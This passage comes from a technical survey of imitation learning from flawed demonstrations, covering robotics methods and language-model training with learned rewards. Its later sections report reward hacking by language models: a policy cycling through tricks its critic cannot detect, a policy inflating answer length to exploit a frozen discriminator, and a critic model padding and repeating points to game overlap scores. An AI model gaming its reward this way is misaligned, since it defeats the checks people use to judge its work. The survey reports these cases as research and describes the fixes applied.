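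Final mistakes can make a task easier for an adversarial agent, as in the last row, because they affect which states it can visit later. Suppose that runs can start in any cell of the corridor, that no recording starts in cell 2, and that any wrong move there traps the agent in the storeroom. A clone has to guess what to do in cell 2. An adversarial agent also tries to match the expert's later visits to cells 3 and 4, which it cannot do from the storeroom, so it has a reason to move right. In Xu and colleagues' worst case, each state is closed off from the others, so an action has no effect on later visits and the task amounts to T separate problems.

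More training cannot make up for having too few demonstrations. In their work on co-pretraining, Xu and colleagues proved a bound for CoPT-AIL in which two terms shrink as the agent trains for more rounds, but a third, on the order of T√(NK/m), stays the same.

### Count and coverage

In these formulas, m is the number of independent samples of the expert's behaviour, so fifty recordings of the same run through the corridor contain no more information than one. Sohm and colleagues' clones played Klask no better when trained on 5 million steps of data than on 80,000.

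The number of demonstrations needed depends on the task. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of human demonstrations with 200 or 300 recordings in each dataset. Policies cloned from a fifth of the data still succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts at lifting a cube or moving a can. But when the robot had to fit a square nut over a rod, or two arms had to pass a hammer between them, policies cloned from even half of the data did substantially worse than those cloned from all of it.

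### The expert's own shortcomings

All these bounds compare the agent with the expert. The distance to the best possible policy has two parts:

best return − agent's return = (best return − expert's return) + (expert's return − agent's return).

The bounds limit only the second bracket. No number of demonstrations reduces the first.

Suppose three of four corridor demonstrations follow the usual route, and one stops at cell 2 as agent A did. With a reward of 1 for each step in cell 4, the demonstrators earn 1.5 on average, while the best policy earns 2. An agent that matches the demonstrators perfectly has an imitation gap of zero, but it still fails in one run out of four. More recordings from the same people would only let it copy this failure rate more precisely.

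Copying the most common action in each state can remove mistakes that only a few demonstrators make, but in this example it makes the result worse. The three good runs each move right from cell 2 once, and the bad run stays there four times. Staying is therefore the most common recorded action in cell 2, and a clone that always stayed there would fail every time. Slow or stuck demonstrators record more time steps, so they count for more than their share of the runs.

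### What graded human data showed

Mandlekar and colleagues measured how demonstrators' skill affects cloning. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced people each recorded 50 runs by remotely controlling simulated robots. The less skilled operators took longer to finish. The table gives success rates in percent for two policies cloned from these runs, a plain one and one with a memory of recent observations.

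| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inexperienced | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| 100 adequate | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| 100 experienced | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| 200 from one experienced person | 95 | 100 | 79 | 84 |

On the harder task, the operators' skill mattered more than the number of recordings. A clone with memory reached 66% with 100 recordings from experienced operators but only 55% with 200 from the other two groups. Adding the inexperienced operators' data to the experienced operators' made the plain clone worse and the clone with memory better. Clumsy demonstrations can therefore be worth keeping if the policy can use them, perhaps because they include situations that skilled operators avoid.

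These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best result from any point in training. They tested only behavioral cloning and offline reinforcement learning.

In another of their datasets, one person recorded a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions. The offline reinforcement learning algorithms received a signal for success, which should have let them tell the two apart, but knowing which demonstrations failed helps only if the algorithm can use that information. Two standard algorithms succeeded in only 45% and 6% of attempts, compared with 64% for the plain clone and 70% for the clone with memory. A third, which also used memory, reached 75%.

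### Human and synthetic experts

Much research on adversarial imitation uses a trained agent as the expert. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. On two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they could compare demonstrations from trained agents with human ones.

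The best settings depended on whether the demonstrations came from humans or synthetic experts. With human data, discriminators worked better when they were smaller, learned more slowly and were more strongly regularised, which suggests that they easily overfit to quirks in human behaviour. Including actions in the discriminator's input helped on most tasks with synthetic experts but hurt performance with human ones. AIRL's reward worked best with synthetic demonstrations, and GAIL's worked best with human ones.

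Orsini and colleagues suspect that the agent could not match the human demonstrations exactly. People sometimes pause to think, and the demonstrators decided when a task was finished, whereas the agent always acted for 200 steps. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward penalises the agent without limit for entering any state that the expert never visited. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so a few unavoidable differences do less harm. Two tasks are too few to establish the cause, and some hammering demonstrations probably failed, but the results are a good reason to doubt that a method tuned on synthetic experts will work as well with human demonstrations.

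### Filtering out bad demonstrations

Deleting the worst demonstrations is an obvious remedy for poor data quality. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven ways of finding bad demonstrations in a simple pick-and-place simulation. A scripted controller produced correct runs, and Bedi deliberately damaged 40% of them.

Tremors, detours and early cut-offs in the demonstrations lowered a clone's success rate from 72% to 55%. Filtering out demonstrations with unusual action statistics raised it to 71%, although results varied widely between the three training runs. When the damaged demonstrations instead showed the gripper opening too early and dropping the object, success fell from 63% to 36%, and the same filter had no effect. The best filter, which compared the positions in each demonstration with those in similar ones, raised success only to 48%. A filter that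 favoured smooth movement lowered success further, to 27%, because it tended to rate faulty demonstrations above correct ones.

Cloning averages over its data, so random wobbles tend to cancel out. But if many runs drop the object at the same stage, averaging preserves that error. A clone that copied the faulty data faithfully would succeed about 60% as often as one trained on correct runs, or in 38% of attempts, which is close to the 36% that Bedi measured.

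A filter that finds bad runs well also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Another filter that considered positions was nearly as good as the best one at detecting early drops, but its policy reached only 37%.

Flaws that human operators introduce naturally are harder to filter out than flaws added deliberately. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on robomimic's recordings from six operators. The table shows the success rates of a modern cloned policy on the nut task. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

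| Which demonstrations to keep | 75 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 225 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| Highest estimated influence on success | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Most varied paths | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

No filtered set was significantly better than the full data, though the results don't rule out a gain of several points. Selecting the most varied paths, a plausible way to improve coverage, kept 75 runs, of which 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. The 75 shortest runs did no better than a random selection, even though 60 of them came from the most skilled operators. Their better technique may have come with less coverage, or the shorter recordings may have held too little data, but the experiment did not separate these explanations.

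*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the spectral power of their movements, which is meant to expose inefficient control, and reports consistent improvements. But Xu and colleagues proved that one score of this type, the total power over all frequencies, equals the squared number of time steps multiplied by the gripper's average squared distance from the origin. Shuffling the order of the positions would not change this score, so it cannot detect shaky movement. In the nut task, it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length.

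Other methods estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports success rates up to 23.2% better in simulation and 30.0% better on real robots than filters that rely on state and action features. It also found that a naive version tends to choose near-duplicates, which leaves much of the task uncovered. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration influences the policy's performance when it acts, which is the influence score in the table. This requires practice runs labeled as successes or failures. In Xu and colleagues' version, scoring the nut task took 300 such runs and 36 hours on a graphics card. The result was not significantly better than a random choice of the same size.

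Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure success. In Xu and colleagues' first evaluation, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the data seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then re-evaluated the same three training runs, changing which version of each policy they scored, the number of test attempts and the starting conditions. Success was then 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the filtered set.

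### Weighting by confidence

Weighting lets a system keep every demonstration but trust some parts more than others. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use a *confidence score*, which can be understood as the probability that a state-action pair came from a good demonstrator. Their two-step method, 2IWIL, needs scores for only a small part of the data.

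1. Train a model on the scored pairs and use it to estimate the confidence of the others.
2. Train GAIL's discriminator, with each demonstrated pair weighted by its confidence divided by the average confidence.

For the four corridor demonstrations, the average confidence is 3/4. Moving right from cell 0 appears in all four runs, three of them good, so its confidence is 3/4 and its weight is 1. Moving right from cell 2 appears only in good runs and gets a weight of 4/3, while staying in cell 2 gets 0. In the weighted data, cells 0 to 3 each account for a sixth of the time and cell 4 for a third, the same as in the original expert's data.

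The other method, IC-GAIL, reaches the same result by mixing three parts of agent experience with one part of low-confidence demonstrations and training the agent until the mixture resembles the full set of demonstrations. The mixture resembles the full set only when the agent's experience resembles the good three quarters of it.

Wu and colleagues found that scoring a small portion of the data significantly improved imitation, but someone has to supply the scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had none when it compared methods that use such scores, so it used each demonstrator's true reward, scaled to a standard range. This kind of test shows what good scores could achieve, but it relies on the true reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without.

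The same paper describes WGAIL, which estimates confidence without extra information. Its formula is

confidence = [(1/D − 1) × π(a | s)]^(1/(β + 1)),

where D is the discriminator's output, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the action and β is a constant. Once the agent matches the demonstrations, D is 1/2 and the confidence depends only on how often the agent takes the action. In the corridor, such an agent stays in cell 2 in four out of seven cases, so staying would get a higher confidence than moving right. Without outside information, the method has to assume that good behaviour is common.

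### Learning from rankings

Judging which of two attempts was better is often easier than scoring either one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations.

1. Give a neural network the states of two runs, i and j, and add up its rewards over each run to get totals R_i and R_j.
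2. Take exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)) as the probability that run j is better.
3. Adjust the network to make the given rankings as probable as possible.
4. Train a policy on the learned reward.

Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations can produce an agent that outperforms every demonstrator. Suppose the only demonstrations come from agents A and B, with A ranked higher, and the reward for being in a cell is a constant w times the cell's number. A's total is 9w and B's is 3w, so any positive w fits the ranking. The best policy under this reward goes to cell 4, which neither agent visited, and earns 14w.

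The improvement depends on the form of the reward. A reward of 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere also ranks A above B, and an agent trained on it would stop at cell 2. If the network learned a separate number for each cell, the ranking would not determine its values for cells 3 and 4. T-REX therefore needs a trend in the ranked runs that continues beyond the best of them.

Brown and colleagues report that T-REX significantly outperformed the demonstrator, including on Atari games, and tolerated modest errors in the ranking. It could also learn without a person comparing attempts, by using the order of attempts made by a learner that gradually improved. *TROFI* (2025) uses the same loss to label stored experience with rewards. It needs rankings for only some of the runs and trains on pairs of partial runs.

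D-REX, a later method from the same group, creates its own rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random action to the clone, and ranks the less random runs higher. T-REX's loss then turns this ranking into a reward. Reported results on Atari games and simulated robots also exceeded the demonstrator's. No person has to rank the runs, but the method assumes that random actions make the behaviour worse. If the demonstrator always stops at cell 2, random actions can occasionally move the clone on to cell 4, and D-REX would then rank the most successful runs lowest.

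### Leaving part of the data unmatched

Optimal transport normally has to match the agent's experience to every demonstration, including bad ones. *Partial transport* matches only a fixed fraction of the experience and demonstrations, selecting the parts that are most alike. The designer has to set that fraction, for example by estimating how many demonstrations are bad.

The four corridor demonstrations contain 24 steps, with 4, 4, 7, 3 and 6 of them in cells 0 to 4. Under full transport, the original expert's route has a transport cost of 5/24 because it does not stop at cell 2, as the bad run does. If only three quarters of the mass has to move, the cost falls to zero, and the agent can ignore the bad run without a penalty.

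The plan leaves out whatever is hardest for the agent to match, whether or not it is bad. An agent that visits cells 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 never reaches the destination, yet its cost is also zero. Exactly three quarters of its steps can be matched to demonstrated visits in the same cells, and the plan discards the demonstrated visits to cell 4. OTR compares the agent with each demonstration separately and keeps the best match, but this is no safer here because agent A matches the failed demonstration perfectly.

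Zhu and colleagues list how to handle such mismatched amounts in a principled way as an open problem. Partial transport does not require the agent to copy everything, but it needs another source of information to determine what to leave out.

### Rewarding what the expert did not do

An agent can also earn a bonus for departing from the demonstrations. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine such a bonus with adversarial imitation in a method called Imitation Learning with Double Exploration, or ILDE. Its reward is

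r(s, a) + λL(s, a) + b(s),

where r comes from a discriminator. L is a curiosity bonus. A network learns from the demonstrations to predict the next state, and L is its prediction error, so the agent earns more for transitions unlike the expert's. The constant λ sets the size of this bonus. The last term, b, rewards states that lie far from others in the agent's recent experience, with distance measured between lists of features.

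RED and ILDE both train a predictor on the demonstrations, but RED rewards the agent for keeping the prediction error small, while ILDE rewards it for making the error large. Which is better depends on whether unfamiliar situations in the task are usually dangerous or usually beneficial.

Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games. The demonstrator was an agent trained on the true score, and the learner was given only a tenth of the demonstrator's play from before it lost its first life. GIRIL, an earlier method, uses only the curiosity bonus. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

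| Game | Expert | GIRIL | ILDE without r | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,918 | 8,524 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| DemonAttack | 8,820 | 72,381 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| BattleZone | 22,410 | 25,203 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Qbert | 6,246 | 76,491 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 20,935 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| StarGunner | 22,495 | 542 | 16,526 | 25,361 |
| Average multiple of expert's score | 1 | 4.87 | 4.71 | 5.33 |

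ILDE beat the expert in all six games. It averaged 4.71 times the expert's score even without any reward for resembling the expert, so most of the gain came from exploration. An improved version of GAIL that used only the discriminator's reward averaged 0.37 times the expert's score, and ILDE without its curiosity bonus averaged 0.64 times. Results also varied greatly between runs, and on Qbert the standard deviation was larger than the average score.

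Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain depends partly on the games rewarding novelty. In many Atari games, a player who survives and scores keeps reaching new screens, so curiosity and the true score reward much the same behaviour. ILDE's advantage was smaller on four simulated control tasks. On the two-legged walker task, ILDE scored 998 and GIRIL scored 997.

Their theory guarantees that a version of the algorithm approaches the best policy for the combined objective of resemblance and novelty, but not that this policy beats the expert. The policy differs from the expert's by design, and whether it earns more of the true reward depends on the task. In the corridor, the agent would earn a curiosity bonus for entering the storeroom because the expert never went in, even if the agent could never get out.

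## Language models trained by comparison with expert text

A language model can gather experience by generating thousands of answers at a time, while a robot needs time and a safe place to practise. In the simplest version of the loop, a prompt is the state, an answer sampled from the model is the agent's experience, and an expert's answer to the same prompt is the demonstration. The rest of the loop works as it does for a robot.

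Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, describe text generation one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token, and the next state is the longer text. The environment is therefore fully known, and only the reward is missing. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a language model on expert answers, is then behavioural cloning. As with other behavioural cloning, errors can compound, here because the model continues from its own tokens.

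They also explain how fine-tuning differs from adversarial training. Let d_E and d be the probabilities that the expert and the model, respectively, give a certain answer to a prompt. Fine-tuning minimises the average of log(d_E / d) over the expert's answers. This average becomes very large if the model almost never gives an answer that the expert sometimes gives, so the model has to spread its probability over everything the expert might say. Adversarial training can instead minimise the average of log(d / d_E) over the model's own answers. The model may then settle on one kind of good answer, but answers the expert would hardly ever give raise the average sharply. d_E is unknown, but an ideal discriminator with output D removes the need to know it, because log D − log(1 − D), the reward in AIRL, equals log(d_E / d).

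### Two versions of one model

The most obvious discriminator would compare the expert's answers with the model's. The expert is often a person or a stronger language model, whose preferred verbs and formatting make its answers recognisable. The discriminator can then learn to detect the author's style, an irrelevant difference like those in Xu and Denil's tests.

Sun and van der Schaar's remedy is to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. They don't train the classifier on the expert's text itself. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed. The classifier gives high scores to answers that take those changes further. It cannot reward anything in the demonstrations that the model didn't learn during fine-tuning.

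The researchers used this score for *best-of-N* selection rather than to train a model. In best-of-N selection, the fine-tuned model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for a task about harmless answers and 42,700 for one about helpful answers. It also judged the results, shown here in percent.

| Task | Selected answer compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
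|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuned model without selection | 67.7 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Harmless | Selection by a reward model trained on preferences | 42.2 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model without selection | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Helpful | Selection by a reward model trained on preferences | 31.8 | 29.8 | 38.3 |

The classifier was thus roughly as useful as a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own, but other reward models also rated this classifier's selections above those of classifiers trained directly on the demonstrations. The models were small even for 2024 (GPT-2 for the harmless task and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for the helpful one).

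### A critic that sees both answers

The classifier in that method never changes, so it cannot correct a model that learns to exploit it. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) returned to the full adversarial loop, in which the policy and its judge train together. They call their method Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO).

It addresses models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The demonstrations contain only the expert's answers, and many different lines of reasoning could lead to each one. To fine-tune on the answer alone, a system would have to add up its probability over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical. RARO learns a reward instead. If a policy maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps it near a reference model, the best policy is

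π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q),

where q is the question, a the answer, π_ref the reference model, and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. From this formula, Cai and colleagues work out how to change r so that the best policy gives the expert's answers a higher probability. The rule is to raise r on the expert's answers and lower it on the policy's own, as in the other adversarial methods.

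The reward comes from a *critic*, a language model that also reasons before it decides. In the first design, the critic saw one answer and had to say whether the expert or the policy wrote it. This became harder as the policy improved, and a critic that can only guess hands out rewards at random. In the final design, the critic sees both answers to the same question, without labels, and names the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards are

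- **critic:** 1 for naming the expert's answer, τ_c for a tie, and 0 for naming the policy's answer
- **policy:** 1 if the critic names the policy's answer, τ_p for a tie, and 0 if it names the expert's.

In the two mathematical tasks, τ_c was 0.55 and τ_p was 0.6. A critic with these rewards should name an answer only if its choice is more than 55% likely to be right.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a question, all exactly as good as the expert's. A critic that has to pick out the expert's answer is right half the time, so about eight of the policy's answers earn 1 and the others earn 0. RARO trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its question, so it would reinforce about eight of the answers even though they are no better than the rest. If the critic can declare a tie, it earns 0.55 by doing so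 and 0.5 on average by guessing. All 16 answers then earn 0.6, and GRPO favours none of them. During training, the share of comparisons in which the critic declared a tie settled at about 70%.

One model serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from earlier in training. Without them, the policy appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and after about 300 steps the critic's own reward began to swing widely. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter model performed on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, when the researchers removed one part of the method at a time.

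| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic does not reason first | 35.9 |
| No earlier answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of ties alone is uncertain. The critic that did not reason output a tie every time, and the policy learned nothing from it.

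### Results with and without a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. The second task used DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 math problems with correct final answers. For poetry, the expert text was about 40,000 published poems by human poets. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

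They compared RARO with four other ways of using the same demonstrations:

- supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers
- fine-tuning on those answers together with explanations that the original model wrote for them
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own
- reinforcement learning with a reward based on the log-probability of the expert's answer after the model's reasoning.

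The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and the share of wins against the human poem for the third. The verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with explanations | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
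| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Log-probability reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every method that didn't use a verifier. Its lead over the best of them on DeepMath grew with model size, from 3.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.0 at 3 billion and 8.2 at 7 billion. Training with a verifier still scored 7 to 10 points higher than RARO at every size. On Countdown, the model trained with RARO learned to try combinations, check them and start again. Its accuracy rose from 33% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens to 61% with a limit of 4,096. The fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% at every limit, so it did better than RARO at the shortest one.

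In the DeepMath experiment, the demonstration is just the correct answer, so a program could have compared it with the model's answer, which is in effect how a verifier works. The experiment shows how close RARO can come without that check, but RARO isn't needed for such a task.

Poetry is a better test because no program can check a poem. RARO raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one from 5.9% to 25.0%. Training was also less steady, and the rewards of both the policy and the critic swung up and down. Cai and colleagues compare this to discriminators that overfit to temporary quirks. The critic's reward for calling a tie may have contributed, since it was only 0.5 in this task, no more than a random guess would earn.

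The critic is also useful after training. When the 7B model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one by knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The main drawback is slower training. Each step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and on Countdown RARO needed more steps to reach the same accuracy.

### Scoring reasoning before it is finished

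If the demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, the reward can cover the steps as well as the answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL for this purpose in a method called R-AIRL. After any token, R-AIRL's critic can estimate the probability D that the reasoning so far belongs to a good example. AIRL's formula then converts D into the reward at that point.

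The critic can score the text at three levels of detail. The *sparse* reward comes only after the last token, the *interval* reward after every 15 tokens, and the *dense* reward after every token. For the first two, the system copies each score back to the tokens before it. It then averages the scores over the whole answer and uses this average to reinforce or discourage every token equally. A low score in the middle therefore lowers the average, but the policy gets no information about which step to change.

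Fanconi and colleagues include text from both the expert and the policy in the good and bad examples, so that the critic can't rely on recognising the expert's style. The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the policy that reaches the same final answer. The bad examples are reasoning by the policy that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors added deliberately, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

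They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems with solutions written by people. Language models wrote the reasoning for MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MedReason, which covers medicine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
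|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
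| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparse reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. Its lead was about 14 to 16 points on arithmetic, but its other leads were less than 2 points and within the margins of error. The verifier did best in all nine cases. A more detailed reward often made training worse. The critic's mistakes about single tokens added noise, and the policy's reward could rise without its accuracy improving.

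R-AIRL also relies on the expert's final answer more than "learned from demonstrations" suggests. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% when the critic's training data ignored whether the policy's answer matched the expert's, and 56% when it took this into account. Matching answers is a simple form of verification that is not available for an essay or a poem. The deliberate errors hardly changed the trained policy's accuracy, but they made the critic much better at choosing among several answers.

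The reward helped most consistently when used to choose among answers. When the critic picked one of 16 answers, it beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the model that dense training had reduced to 38.4%, but that model still scored below the fine-tuned model.

The critic could also find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the largest sudden drop in the dense reward. With Llama3.1-8B, this drop came within one token of the change in 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the critic had been trained on the same kinds of errors, so the test does not measure how often it would find mistakes that models make on their own.

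### Eight features and a logistic classifier

It is hard to tell what a critic made from a large network rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which limits the discriminator to eight features that an engineer can name, much as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. Two of the features are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. Five are the shares of the answer that belong to automatically detected topics, and the last is the answer's length.

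The discriminator is a logistic classifier. Its 44 terms are the features, their squares and the product of each pair of features. It multiplies each term by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability D. The reward is log D. While the policy trains, the system keeps refitting the weights to distinguish the policy's recent answers from the expert's.

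The experts in these experiments were other language models, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans. GPT-5.1 answered prompts from a public dataset, with one version for adults and one for children, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations for a second dataset. PARED learns a separate reward for each audience and trains one policy to serve both.

The classifier was good at telling expert answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. On new prompts, it scored a random expert answer higher than a random model answer in 83% of cases for adults and 91% for children. This figure is its *AUC*, which would be 50% for random scores. The classifier was much less useful for choosing the best of 16 answers by the same model. Excluding ties, the chosen answer beat a random alternative in 54.1% of comparisons for adults, which could be chance, and 62.7% for children.

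Identifying which model wrote an answer and picking the best of several answers require different information. If GPT-5.1 always writes longer answers than GPT-OSS-20B, length is enough to identify the author perfectly, but it is little help in picking the best of 16 similarly short answers. Wiliński and colleagues also found that the 16 answers tended to be alike, which left few distinct options to choose from.

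Training on the reward worked better. The next table shows how often each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B beat the original model according to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a percentage excluding ties. "Scores only" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 57.9 |
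| PARED | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Scores only | 72.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then scores only | 73.8 | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone was better than PARED alone, and the combination was better than either. With 500, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning, though the margins of error overlap slightly. The discriminator added nothing to the two quality scores it was built on when the model had not been fine-tuned first, but it helped a great deal after fine-tuning, perhaps because the model was already good and raising the scores alone moved it away from the demonstrations. This advantage did not hold for every model. With Gemma 3-4B, training on the scores after fine-tuning reached 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED.

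A higher win rate also did not always mean a closer match to the expert's features. The distance between the policy's features and the expert's fell by about 69% in training that started from the original Qwen model, but grew in the runs that started from a fine-tuned model.

### When longer answers earned more

The eight features showed how a policy exploited its reward. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once to a fine-tuned Qwen model, froze it, and trained the policy on it. The policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the expert's answers averaged 532.

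The weights explain why. For adults, the classifier multiplied length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, by 2.57 and its square by 2.75. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore added

2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.52 − 0.08) ≈ 2.4

to the total, if the other features and their products with length stayed the same. This multiplies the odds that an answer came from the expert by more than ten. Length had helped to separate the two authors at the start, and nothing in the frozen formula said when to stop.

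By the end, the AUC was 0.076, so the policy's answers scored higher than the expert's in about 92% of comparisons. Its win rate against the original model was 58.1%, well below the 79.0% it would have had without this training. The length and the win rate both showed that something had gone wrong here, although a reward above the expert's can be a sign of better behaviour.

Refitting the discriminator during training largely solved the problem. Once the policy's answers became too long, length no longer indicated that an answer was the expert's. Answers stayed near 648 tokens, the AUC was about 0.54, and the win rate was 85.8%. The corridor agent that lingered in cell 2 needed the same correction.

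Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. When the policy started from the original model, leaving length out was clearly better even with refitting, at 84.6% compared with 72.1%. But engineers can remove such a feature only if they suspect it, and a large network has no labelled weight for length to inspect.

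### Paying for overlap with human comments

Direct measures of overlap between texts can fail in a similar way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models to write a critique of two answers and pick the better answer. A model rewarded only for the right pick can succeed by guessing. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for about 26% of its correct picks. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic.

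The first measure was *recall*, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to write far too many points. If a person makes two points and the model makes 20 that include both, its recall is perfect. The training reward went up, while performance on separate tests went down.

They switched to the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

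F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The critique with 20 points now has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, too low for the bonus, which required more than 0.5. After long training, however, the model learned another way to raise the score, by repeating identical critiques. Suppose a person makes two points and the model makes one of them along with three wrong ones. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states its correct point ten times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61, enough for the bonus.

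Wang and colleagues then told the language model that computed the overlap to check for repeated arguments first, and they gave the bonus only if the model being trained picked the right answer. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the overlap reward did better on all seven benchmarks than one rewarded only for picking the right answer. Each fix closed a loophole the researchers had already seen, so another kind of padding could still earn the bonus.

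### Learning from the actions the expert did not take

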